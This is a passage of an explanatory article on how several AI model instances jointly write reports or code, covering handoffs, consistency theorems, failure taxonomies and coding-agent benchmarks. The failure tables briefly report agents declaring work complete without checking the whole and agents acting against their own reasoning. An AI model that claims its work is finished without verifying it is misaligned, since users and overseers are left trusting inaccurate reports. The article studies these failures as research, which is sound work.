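# Accountability and coherence when many AI model instances write one output

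## How several model instances come to write one document or program

A multi-agent system is a program in which several copies of an AI language model work on one task, each in its own conversation. Developers use such systems to write research reports, software and scientific papers. One copy may look up prices while another reads safety rules, and a third may then turn both sets of notes into a single document for the customer. The document usually doesn't show which copy did which part.

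Coherence and accountability are harder to ensure when several model instances write one output and none of them has read everything that went into it. The output is coherent if its parts agree with one another and together do what the customer asked. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain the result, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

### One model, separate contexts

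An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Its *context* is everything it can read when it produces its next words: instructions, files, earlier messages, and the results of any searches or programs it has run. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines a multi-agent system as several instances, each with its own context, and code that coordinates them.

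Copies of the same model can disagree because their output depends on each copy's history as well as on the model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) formalizes this by giving agent *i* a history *h*(*i*,*t*) at step *t*, which the model uses to select the agent's next action. Two agents running the same model can therefore reasonably do different things when their histories differ. Most systems also pick words partly at random, so even identical histories can lead to different text.

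Suppose a city asks for a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones. One instance reads the asset register and counts 412 buses, including reserves. Another reads the timetable and counts 380, the number on the road each day. Both counts are correct, but the report contradicts itself if the section on purchase costs uses 412 and the section on charging uses 380. Neither instance can detect the contradiction, because neither has read the other's source. The size of the fleet is a *seam*, a place where work by different instances must agree. In a program, the typical seam is an interface, such as the name and inputs of a function that one instance writes and another instance's code calls.

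In the design that Anthropic recommends as a starting point, a *lead agent* divides the task and starts other instances, called *subagents*, to do parts of it and report back. The lead agent usually joins the results. A subagent's instructions are its *brief*, and any transfer of work or information between instances is a *handoff*.

Little context passes between a lead instance and its subagents. Anthropic's developer manual, *Subagents in the SDK*, says that a new subagent's context contains its own standing instructions, the brief, descriptions of the tools it may use and, by default, a file of project-wide notes. It doesn't contain the lead's conversation or search results. If the lead has decided that "fleet" includes reserves, the subagent has this information only if it is in the brief or the project notes. Only the subagent's final message goes back to the lead, which may summarise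 it before the user sees it. The exception is a *fork*, a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far, though what it reads afterwards still stays in its own context.

Most systems can keep an *execution trace*, a record of the messages, tool calls and outputs during a run. The trace may contain a detail that was lost in a handoff, but an instance can use that detail only if that part of the trace is in its context.

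### Reasons to divide the work

Work is usually split among instances because a model's context is finite and its answers can get worse as that context fills with irrelevant material. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), but the diagnosis needs only 50 to 100 of them. A subagent can read the whole history and return a short version to the lead agent. This keeps irrelevant material out of the lead's context, but the subagent has to decide what to leave out without knowing for certain what the lead will need.

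Another reason to divide the work is speed. Subtasks that run at the same time take only as long as the slowest one, rather than the sum of their times, but coordination adds overhead, and controlled comparisons are needed to tell whether division helps overall. Division also lets each instance specialise. This is useful because an agent with dozens of tools may pick the wrong one, and because some instructions are hard to combine, such as being patient with customers and being strict when reviewing code.

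Finally, a separate instance can check the work. A verifier that runs a program's tests needs the program and the criteria for success, but not the history of how the program was written, so this handoff requires relatively little context. The check depends heavily on the criteria, however. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives.

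Anthropic advises dividing work by what each instance needs to know rather than by type of work. For example, one instance can research the Asian market while another researches the European market. But planning, writing and testing a software feature all require the same knowledge, so giving each task to a different instance creates what Anthropic calls a "telephone game", in which each handoff loses some detail.

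### From request to delivery

LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes a freely available research system whose stages are easy to follow with the bus report.

A model first asks the city's official for anything missing from the request, perhaps the planning period or the budget. It then summarizes the exchange in a statement of what the report must deliver. LangChain calls this statement a research brief. It applies to the whole job, unlike the brief that each subagent gets. A lead agent, the "supervisor", reads the research brief and decides whether the job can be split into independent topics. For the buses, these might be purchase prices, charging equipment and winter range.

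Each topic goes to a subagent, which is told to cover only that topic and leave the full scope to the supervisor. The subagents search and read in parallel. When one finishes, it calls the model once more to write an answer with citations, leaving out raw web pages and failed searches. The supervisor compares the answers with the research brief and can start more subagents to fill gaps. Once the supervisor judges the findings sufficient, the model writes the entire report in a single call, using the research brief and all the findings.

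By then, a fact from a web page has been rewritten twice, once in the subagent's clean answer and once in the report. A qualification such as "including reserves" has to be kept both times.

LangChain's pipeline ends with the writing, but other designs add a final check. In *ReasFlow* (2026), a system for research in applied mathematics, a coordinating agent joins the chapters of a paper and fixes errors until the file compiles cleanly. It then runs one review for missing content and another for writing quality, and revises after each. A file can compile cleanly even if two chapters define the same symbol differently.

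### Four arrangements

Researchers often classify these systems by who can send messages to whom. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents with no links, a centralised form in which every worker exchanges messages with a lead, a decentralised form in which everyone can reach everyone, and a hybrid of the last two. Who writes the final text matters at least as much for coherence, and the message links don't determine this, since a centralised system can have one writer or many.

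#### Many readers, one writer

In LangChain's design, the subagents' work is combined as findings, before any finished prose exists. The writer sees the whole report and all the findings but has read none of the sources. If two findings give 412 and 380 with no indication of what was counted, the writer cannot resolve the difference. In earlier versions, the subagents wrote sections of the report in parallel, but the team abandoned this because the reports were disjointed.

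#### Separate section writers with an integrator

Other developers have kept parallel writing and tried to fix its problems with planning and editing. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a detailed version. Several planners search independently and propose outlines, which the system merges into one specification that lists each section's scope, questions, required cases and some provisional sources. Every section writer receives the user's request, the complete specification and one assignment, then researches and writes its section without waiting for the others. Ordinary code puts the sections in order without removing overlaps. A "Global Editor" then reads the full draft, looks for conflicts and decides which section should keep repeated material, and "Local Editors" revise one section each.

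Inconsistencies can arise here at section boundaries and in any term or figure that two sections share. The editors all see the whole text, provided it fits in their context, but not the research behind it. They work with the facts and citations already in the draft, and the plan is not revised after the research begins. An editor who finds 412 in one section and 380 in another can make the sections agree, but if the draft does not explain the difference, the editor cannot find out which number belongs in each section.

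Designs of this kind differ in how much information each section's writer gets about neighbouring sections. In *SearchArt* (2026), each chapter's writer gets the request and the outline and evidence for its own chapter, and a later agent edits the full text for flow. SearchArt generates the reference list with code, so that each citation number matches one piece of evidence.

#### Agents editing a shared workspace

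In software, several instances often change the same code at the same time. Commonly, each instance works on a separate copy, and the copies are merged later. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that this only postpones conflicts between their changes. For example, one instance may write code that relies on a function's current inputs while another changes those inputs in its own copy. The merged program then breaks, even though each copy worked.

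Their alternative keeps everyone in one workspace and checks each edit on arrival. Every file *g* has a version number that goes up by one with each change, and the system records which version of each file an agent last read. It accepts the agent's edit only if

version read(*g*) = current version(*g*), for every file *g* that the agent has read.

Say an agent has read version 4 of a price table and is writing a cost calculator that uses it. If another agent saves version 5 in the meantime, the system rejects the calculator and identifies the outdated file, so the first agent can reread it and try again. This rule guarantees that agents work from current files, but two agents can still understand the same file differently, so Liu and colleagues also have agents leave comments in the code with their name and the purpose of each block.

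In this arrangement, the agents' work meets at shared files and interfaces. A manager agent divides up the files, reviews the changes, runs the tests and is the only agent that can commit the result. It therefore comes closest to seeing the whole program, while the other agents see the files they have opened.

#### Peers without a lead

Some recent designs have no lead. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents take tasks from a common queue, which shows the owner of each task, and publish short entries to a common log. An entry can record a finding, a failed approach or a completed task. Agents don't edit old entries. An agent that discovers a defect adds a new entry recording when the defect occurs. Each agent submits its own complete solution, which may include components from its peers, so there is no joint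 final text. The seams in each solution are the places where the agent has built in something a peer made, and a bad component can end up in several solutions.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, go further and give the agents no roles or assignments. Each agent publishes messages to a store and searches it for what others have found. A search returns only a fixed number of messages, so an agent doesn't have to read the whole store. In each message, the agent must state which earlier messages or documents it used and what each contributed. This provides good *provenance*, the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it, but agents never see who wrote the messages they read.

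### Four questions inside the word "responsible"

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "clear accountability" as an advantage of having a lead, along with having all decisions in one place. This makes it easier to find the decision that went wrong, but it doesn't establish whether anyone has to answer for it. People use the word "responsible" both for the source of a mistake and for whoever must answer for it.

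Legal philosophers recognized long ago that "responsible" is ambiguous. The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells H. L. A. Hart's story of a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, got drunk every night, and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" refers to a duty and the second to a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes both from a further sense, in which it is proper to hold someone accountable for what they did.

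Work by many instances raises four questions that need separate answers. Suppose the bus report goes out with charging points for 380 vehicles when the city needed them for 412.

Authorship attribution means identifying who wrote a passage. In LangChain's design, the final writer writes every passage, so attribution is nearly useless for tracing a mistake.

Failure attribution means identifying whose error caused a failure. The instance responsible may have written none of the report. For example, the lead may not have specified in its brief which buses to count. The answer also depends on the comparison being made. Lu and colleagues point out that removing an agent, giving it a different model and improving its instructions are three different tests of how much it matters. If the whole system stops when the lead is removed, as it may, that shows the lead was indispensable but is little evidence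 of whether it made a mistake.

The arrangement usually determines which instance must repair an error, and it may be one that did nothing wrong. The LongCat team's Global Editor assigns the correction to a section. In Mao and colleagues' system, before an agent submits its solution, it must deal with any published defect that affects that solution, even if another agent introduced the defect. Sometimes no instance is responsible. An *unowned claim* is a statement that no instance had the task of checking, or that none can trace to evidence. The figure of 380 could easily be one.

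Accountability concerns who answers to the user. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, describes responsibility in its basic sense as the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. A model instance can generate text of that form, but bearing the consequences is a separate matter. The legal scholar Peter Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016), accordingly treats attribution, accountability and liability as distinct parts of what Hart called liability-responsibility. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents: a measure of how much a party contributed to an outcome must still be connected to a decision about who bears responsibility for it. A perfect trace might show that one subagent's omission led to the missing charging points, but the city would still need to know which company or official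 has to fix the problem.

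## Why parts that are each correct can fail to fit together

### Choices that the brief leaves open

A subagent writing about chargers for electric buses has to decide whether "fleet" includes reserves, which year's prices to use and how far to round them. The brief rarely covers all of this, so the subagent decides the rest as it writes, often without mentioning it. A single writer can look back at its earlier choices and stick to them, but several writers who can't see one another's text may choose differently, even if each follows its brief exactly.

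Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made this argument in a June 2025 post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent builds the moving background and another builds the bird. As Floyd recounts in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, the background comes back looking like Super Mario Bros., and the bird neither looks nor moves like the one in the game. If both subagents are given the full request, the pipes and the bird are recognisably from Flappy Bird but drawn in different styles, because the request didn't specify a style and neither subagent could see what the other was drawing.

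In a conversation that jxnl wrote up in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan's preferred remedy is to have the agents work in sequence, so that the second has the full history of the first's work. This gives up the speed of parallel work, and on long tasks that history outgrows the model's context. Cognition (2026) has since built a few multi-agent designs into Devin.

The same thing happens in software, where tests make it easier to see. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two agents that start from the same program, which reads and writes prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, a temporary store of prices already looked up, and changes the existing update function to clear the old price from it. The other adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes straight to the database. Each change works alone, so a reviewer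 who read only one would find nothing wrong, and the two merge without a conflict. But when a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program can still return the cached 100. The first agent's change created a rule that every price update must clear the cache, and the second agent had no way to know about it.

The argument applies only when one piece depends on a decision made in another. Floyd's counterexample is a search for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, where no lookup constrains any other. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* similarly concludes that systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that mainly write. But Floyd points out that two readers can still produce conflicting results if the task is so vague that each has to decide what it means, as with the two counts of the city's buses.

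### How small disagreements add up

Suppose four writers face ten shared choices, and on each choice there is a 95% chance that all four agree. If the choices are independent, the probability that they agree on everything is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

So about 40% of the reports would contain at least one clash, even though any particular choice rarely causes one. With fifty choices, only about 8% of the reports would have no clash.

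Adding writers also makes agreement less likely. Suppose the 95% comes from four writers who each independently take the usual option about 98.7% of the time (0.987^4 ≈ 0.95). Eight such writers would all take it on a given choice about 90% of the time, and on all ten choices about 36% of the time.

The 60% figure assumes that disagreements are independent, which is a strong assumption. A writer who misreads the whole request may depart from the others on all ten choices at once. The share of consistent reports could be as high as 95%, if all the disagreements fall in the same 5% of reports, or as low as 50%, if no report has more than one disagreement, so 60% is towards the pessimistic end of the range.

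A shared glossary removes some of the choices. If it settles six of the ten and every writer follows it, the probability of full agreement rises to 0.95^4, or about 81%. A complete glossary would raise it to 100%, but the lead agent can only list choices it has thought of. It might well define "fleet" but forget to specify a drawing style. A glossary can also spread errors. If it wrongly defines the fleet as the 380 buses on the road, all four sections will repeat the mistake.

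Copies of one model may have a similar effect without a glossary, because their shared training probably gives them many of the same habits. They may agree more than 95% of the time. But they can also share a mistake. If all four assume that reserves don't count, the report will be coherent, but the city will be 32 charging points short.

### When the context doesn't determine the right answer

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for when an agent can be sure of acting correctly. Let *x* be a possible state of the world, *C*(*x*) the set of valid actions in that state, and Ω(*x*) what the agent observes. For a model instance, the observation is its context.

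Suppose a brief asks for one charging point per bus in "the fleet". The city could mean all 412 buses or only the 380 on the road. The wording is the same either way, so the writer can't tell which is meant. If the writer must give a single number, it will be wrong under at least one of these meanings, because the first requires 412 charging points and the second requires 380.

Heng's theorem generalises this. A policy is a rule that selects an action for each observation. There is a policy that always acts validly if and only if, for every observation *y*, the worlds that produce *y* have at least one valid action in common:

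⋂ *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *x* with Ω(*x*) = *y*.

This holds because a policy takes the same action in all worlds that give it the same observation, so if it is always valid, that action must be valid in each of them. Conversely, if the worlds behind each observation share a valid action, a policy that takes that action is always valid.

The difficulty depends on which actions count as valid. It disappears if the report may recommend "412 charging points with reserves, 380 without", because this answer is valid in both worlds. Heng acknowledges that a cautious action can avoid the difficulty in this way. Prose can often include such an answer, but an order for chargers needs a single number.

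#### Why guessing succeeds at most one time in *k*

The agent could also choose at random. Suppose *k* worlds look identical and no action is valid in more than one of them. Let *p*(*i*) be the probability that the agent acts validly in world *i*. Since it can't tell the worlds apart, it has the same probabilities of choosing each action in all of them. The sets of valid actions don't overlap, so

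*p*(1) + *p*(2) + … + *p*(*k*) ≤ 1,

and at least one of these probabilities is no greater than 1/*k*. With two possible fleet sizes, a coin flip gives the writer a 50% chance in either world. Always answering 380 gives it 100% in one and zero in the other.

This limit applies to the worst case, and to the average when all *k* worlds are equally likely. The theorem still allows for models that usually fill gaps correctly. If 95% of cities that write "fleet" mean the buses on the road, a model that knows this can be right 95% of the time, though it will be wrong for every city that means something else. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious the remaining errors are.

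#### What messages, questions and further reading can change

Adding agents, whether to debate or to review, can't recover a fact that none of them has observed. Heng proves this one message at a time. An agent's first message can depend only on what it has observed, and each later message only on that and the messages before it. Everything the team writes is therefore determined by what its members observed and any random choices they make.

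The bus report is different because the instances together have the facts they need. A message explaining what each number counts could resolve the contradiction, and a message could also fix the stale price. Heng treats such cases as failures of the team's procedure, not as problems that are impossible to solve. But a message only helps if the recipient uses it, and *CooperBench* (2026) describes merges that failed even though both coding agents had explained their plans.

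The impossibility result doesn't cover the second Flappy Bird attempt, because there is no hidden fact about the right drawing style. Either style would do if both agents used it. Naming one style in both briefs would be enough, whereas a rule such as "copy the background's style" would help only if the bird's designer could see the background. Heng accepts that a team can know enough and still fail to decide, and leaves that problem to a companion paper.

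Asking the city what it means by "fleet" counts as a new observation. Heng shows that questions help exactly when some sequence of them can sort the look-alike worlds into groups that each share a valid action. With *b* bits of information, the best guaranteed chance of success is at most 1/⌈*k*/2^*b*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For three look-alike worlds, one yes-or-no answer raises the limit from one third to one half, and a second can remove it. Reading more also helps only if it tells these worlds apart. One sentence from the city's official might reveal what the city meant, but ten more articles about electric buses won't.

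Heng illustrated the theorem with a test in which a model, gpt-6-sol, read a log of 60 events and had to name the current version of a shared setting. In the log, three teams changed the setting, reversed changes and reapplied them. The model succeeded in all 40 tasks when the last event was visible. Heng then hid that event, so that the log was compatible with three answers and guessing would give about 13 correct. The model got between 12 and 17, depending on its reasoning effort. A planner and a verifier together got 13, and a majority vote over five attempts got 13 of 39. The score returned to 40 when the model was given either a tool that could read the missing event or a sentence stating the current version.

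Heng had built the tasks so that this information was missing, so the low scores are weak evidence about ordinary work. The drop in the model's stated confidence, from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, is more interesting. If a model can detect that it is guessing, a developer can instruct it to ask instead. But not every model guessed at random. In a follow-up with 80 new tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, answered 76 of them as if the hidden event had changed nothing, which was always wrong. Several copies with that habit would mostly have agreed on wrong answers.

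Giving every agent every fact would avoid such gaps, but contexts are finite. Finding the fewest facts that an agent needs is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Heng's more practical procedure finds two situations that the agent can't distinguish but that require different rules about what is valid, adds a fact that separates them, and repeats. In simulated purchasing projects, this kept enough information available at 28% of the cost of sharing every field. But the procedure needs a list of the possible situations, and the lead agent in the bus example may not have realised that "fleet" had two meanings.

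### When valid pieces don't form a whole

The sections of a report may not fit together even if every writer has complete information. Suppose one section plans for 412 buses, another gives a price of $400,000 per bus, and a third sets the total purchase cost at $150 million. Any two of these figures could be true together, but not all three, because 412 buses at that price cost $164.8 million. No single section contains the rule that the total must equal the number of buses times the price.

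In Heng's version, two agents share a budget of ten units. Each sees that nothing has been spent and decides to spend six, which is allowed, but together they spend twelve. Heng tested whether more information would prevent this by giving teams a task with a limit of 20 command runs for the whole team. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs of the task. Teams that could see the current total used fewer commands but still exceeded the limit in four runs out of five. No team exceeded it when the surrounding program refused the twenty-first command, or when each role had its own fixed quota. This was a small test on one task, but it supports Heng's conclusion that somebody or something has to enforce a shared limit.

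Checks between pairs of agents can also miss a contradiction. Heng's simplest example has three conditions:

*A* = *B*, *B* = *C*, *A* ≠ *C*.

Three conditions might require that *A* equal *B*, that *B* equal *C*, and that *A* differ from *C*. Any two can hold together, but all three can't, since the first two make *A* equal to *C*. For any number *k*, there are sets of conditions that can't all hold together even though any *k* of them can, so checking a fixed number of conditions at a time won't always reveal a conflict.

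Database researchers proved in the early 1980s that pairwise checks are guaranteed to show that all the parts fit together only if the overlaps between them form a tree, with no loops. Heng applies this to teams with a lead. If the lead holds every shared figure and reconciles each writer's part with those figures, the connections form a star, which is a kind of tree. A lead that receives only summaries may not hold those figures.

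Pairwise checks miss the contradiction in the triangle when agents compare what each considers *possible*, but comparing the values they have committed to reveals it. Many inconsistencies in a finished report should therefore be easier to find than one might expect from the theorem, at least for a reader who compares every shared value.

Heng found this problem when agents matched terms across several vocabularies. Each agent saw only two vocabularies and decided which terms meant the same thing. In 9 of 40 tasks, the merged answers linked two different terms from a single vocabulary through a chain of matches. Checking each pair of vocabularies caught none of these conflicts, while checking the whole network caught all nine. A single agent that saw all the vocabularies left no such conflicts. The repair was also uncoordinated. The system reported each conflict to all the agents involved,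 and each deleted its own match, so they removed 47 matches to resolve nine conflicts.

### Merging answers by majority

A lead agent may also give several subagents the same questions and take the majority answer to each. The majority answers can be inconsistent even if each subagent's answers are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. In the example below, all three subagents accept that the city can electrify its whole fleet by 2030 if and only if the buses can cover the longest route in winter and the depot can get enough power.

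| | Can the buses cover the longest route in winter? | Can the depot get enough power by 2030? | Can the whole fleet be electric by 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subagent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Subagent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The merged report would accept both requirements and reject the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Any rule that counts all voters equally and decides each statement in the same way, from the votes on that statement alone, will give incomplete or inconsistent results for some combination of consistent opinions.

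The lead can avoid the contradiction by taking votes only on the two requirements and drawing the conclusion from the results. It would then answer yes, even though two of the three subagents answered no. It could also adopt one subagent's entire answer. The dilemma doesn't arise when each section has one author, because there are no competing votes to combine. Contradictions between those sections come from their authors' separate choices.

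### Older arguments about human teams

Melvin Conway, a computer scientist, observed in the 1960s that the design of a system tends to copy the communication structure of the organisation that built it. Floyd applies this observation, known as Conway's law, to agents, arguing that a developer who divides a job between a researcher, a writer and a critic also decides where the parts of the work will have to fit together.

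Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to keep in agreement. Four writers have 6 pairs and eight have 28. Brooks also thought a coherent design had to come from one person or a few who agreed. Heng's results qualify the counting argument, since a hundred agents in a simple chain can be easier to keep consistent than five whose work all overlaps.

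### How often the parts clash

None of these arguments gives a failure rate. The 95% in the example is invented, and Heng's theorem shows when failure is possible but not how often agents end up in that position.

Xia and colleagues' results show how much a measured failure rate can depend on the choice of tasks. In one experiment, they changed the name, inputs or return type of functions in Django, a widely used web framework, while an agent wrote code that relied on the old version. The two changes merged cleanly every time, but the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. An accurate message about the finished change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. In another, agents worked on 417 pairs of tasks from Django's actual history, and 1 of 834 runs had a failure that appeared only when the changes were combined.

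The first experiment guaranteed that the agent would rely on something that had changed. The second used changes that people had already reviewed and accepted, so development and review may have already removed conflicts. Xia and colleagues therefore say that the failure rate in the constructed cases does not estimate how often agents' work conflicts in practice. Measuring that would require records of what parallel agents produced before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

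## What execution records show about failures between agents

Execution traces come close to being such records. They usually include mistakes that an agent later repaired, and readers can often work out from them how two agents came to disagree. Since 2025, several research groups have read hundreds of traces and sorted the failures into a taxonomy, or list of types.

### How researchers build a taxonomy from traces

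Researchers first choose which traces to read. Some include every run, and others include only the failed ones, which limits what they can conclude. Two or more people then read a first batch without a list of categories and write a short note on each problem they find, which social scientists call open coding. They merge notes that describe the same problem, define each remaining type, and keep reading traces until no new types appear.

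Annotators then apply the definitions to the same traces without consulting each other. Raw agreement can be misleading here, because two people who rarely report a problem will agree on most traces whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

where *p* is the share of traces on which the annotators agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each report overwritten files in 20 of 100 traces, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Two people reporting at random at that rate would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of traces, so κ = 0.22/0.32 ≈ 0.69. A high κ means that trained readers apply the definitions in the same way. They could still all be missing a problem that no definition covers.

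### MAST

Many later studies start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three groups. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) developed it from a close reading of 150 traces. To test the definitions, three annotators labelled a handful of traces at a time, and their agreement reached a κ of 0.88. A language model then applied the taxonomy to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent systems.

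| Group | Share of all labels | Most frequent modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating steps, not recognising when to stop, disobeying the task specification |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting from the task, not asking for clarification |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly, checking too little or not at all, stopping too early |

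These figures are from the final version. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which come from an earlier version with just over 200 traces.

The second group contains fewer misunderstandings between agents than its name suggests. Its largest mode, with 13.2% of all labels, is an agent reasoning one way and acting another, which an agent working alone can also do. Withholding information from another agent accounts for 0.85% and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) re-examined traces with a label from this group for cases in which one agent had failed to take account of what its partner knew. They set aside 258 traces from AG2, one of the seven systems, after finding in a sample of eight that the agent's partner was only a program for running code. Among 242 traces from other systems, they found 39 clear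 cases. Their criteria were strict because they wanted material for a test, so the other 203 labels aren't necessarily wrong. But the 32.3% figure probably overstates the share of failures caused by agents misunderstanding one another.

The agents ran on GPT-4o and on Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the shares are weak evidence of which failures are most common today.

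Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two of the systems. ChatDev, in which model instances play the staff of a software company, originally solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). After the researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that junior agents could no longer end a discussion on their own, it solved 11 (34.4%). In a second attempt, they replaced ChatDev's fixed sequence of stages with a loop that ended only when the "chief technology officer" confirmed that the reviews had been dealt with, and it solved 13 (40.6%). The model was the same throughout. Both changes helped, but ChatDev still failed most of the tasks. On school mathematics problems, a clearer prompt raised the accuracy of AG2 running on GPT-4 from about 85% to 90%, while splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier made hardly any difference.

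### The same tasks with and without subagents

Every trace in MAST's collection comes from a multi-agent system, so it is hard to tell which failures are due to dividing the work. A single agent can also repeat steps, misread the task or stop too early. Separating the two requires running the same tasks with a single agent, because even careful annotation of the failed runs can't show whether they would have failed without the division.

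Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested three coding agents: Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code running Kimi K3. In each, a main agent decides during the run whether to start subagents and what to give them. Each agent attempted 354 tasks twice, once with subagents enabled and once with them disabled, using the same model, prompt and time limit. The 2,124 runs would cost $20,780 at standard prices.

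A hundred of the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and involve fixing one issue in existing software. The others are much longer. RepoZero tasks require translating a package into another programming language, and NL2Repo tasks require building a package from a written specification. ProgramBench tasks require rebuilding a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code the agent can't read. Each LoopsBench task is a series of development jobs that depend on one another.

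| Tasks solved, without → with subagents | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| RepoZero (150) | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo (26) | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| ProgramBench (50) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| LoopsBench (28) | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |
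| All 354 tasks | 41.2% → 43.5% | 46.3% → 34.5% | 43.8% → 38.4% |
| Tokens per solved task, in millions | 7.7 → 24.1 | 8.4 → 16.0 | 5.8 → 15.5 |

Overall, Claude Code solved 42 fewer tasks with subagents and Kimi Code 19 fewer, and both declines are statistically significant. Codex solved eight more, which could easily be chance. Total token use rose in every case, to between 1.41 and 3.31 times what it was without subagents.

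Subagents did better on larger jobs. Averaged over the three agents, they lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points on RepoZero and raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench, which requires the most code. But the LoopsBench gains are small when counted in whole tasks. Claude Code improved the most, from two tasks to six.

Working in parallel also did not save time on average. The mean run was longer with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. In 366 cases, an agent solved the same task both with and without subagents, and the run with subagents was faster in only 102 of them.

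Li and colleagues also point out that each mode solved some tasks the other didn't, which they take as a sign that subagents can extend what a coding agent can do. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Codex solved nine tasks only with subagents and nine others only without them. But the researchers ran each task only once in each mode, so luck alone could produce this split.

Some of the individual successes are more convincing. In one ProgramBench task, Codex had to rebuild the environment for the game Halite. The main agent and a subagent each built a version, and the main agent combined the subagent's map with its own message handling. The result passed 292 of 391 tests, whereas the version Codex made without subagents didn't build. Subagents also helped when they checked the main agent's assumptions early enough for it to change course. In these cases, the main agent understood both pieces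 of work well enough to choose between them or combine them.

### How the coding agents got in each other's way

Annotators read all 1,062 traces of runs with subagents enabled, comparing each with the trace of the same agent working alone on the same task. Two people labelled each trace independently (κ = 0.77), and a senior author settled the disagreements they couldn't resolve. They found 804 coordination failures across 650 runs and sorted them into 28 patterns. The table lists the types most directly relevant to coherence.

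| Type of failure | Instances | Share of the 804 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write to the same or related files without coordinating | 213 | 26.5% |
| No agent has the job of doing a necessary piece of work | 16 | 2.0% |
| Agents build connected parts without agreeing on the interface | 5 | 0.6% |
| The main agent declares the job complete without fully checking the whole | 18 | 2.2% |
| An agent merges changes after the verification | 7 | 0.9% |

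Uncoordinated writes made up 62.9% of Codex's failures. In 120 of the 213 cases, one agent overwrote the deliverable itself. The version check that Liu and colleagues propose would stop some of these, because it rejects an edit when a file has changed since the agent last read it.

Many other failures depended on the time limit. In 154 instances, the main agent started so many subagents that the run had too little time or computing budget left for essential work, and in 128 a subagent stopped before finishing its work. Kimi Code's attempt to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, illustrates both problems. The main agent gave 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours, although the whole run had only 40 minutes. Two subagents reported back in time, the main agent never put the pieces together, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.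 A longer limit would presumably have reduced failures of this kind and perhaps increased the others, because more runs would have reached the stage where the parts have to fit together.

#### The module that nobody had to write

In one NL2Repo task, Kimi Code had to reconstruct a Python package called "verifiers". The main agent started five subagents. One got the parsers and scoring rubrics, another the utilities and scripts, and the other three the documentation, the example environments and a mock client for testing. None of them got the core module, which defines the environments that much of the package relies on.

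A reviewer who compared each subagent's work with its brief could have approved all five pieces. Finding the omission required comparing the assignments with everything the package needed, and only the main agent was in a position to do that. One subagent did report that it couldn't test the package end to end because the environment classes were missing. The submitted package passed none of the official tests.

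#### An integer and a string

Another NL2Repo task was to reconstruct python-fsutil, a package for working with files. Kimi Code's main agent had some subagents write the functions and another write the tests, but didn't give them a complete description of the functions' inputs and outputs.

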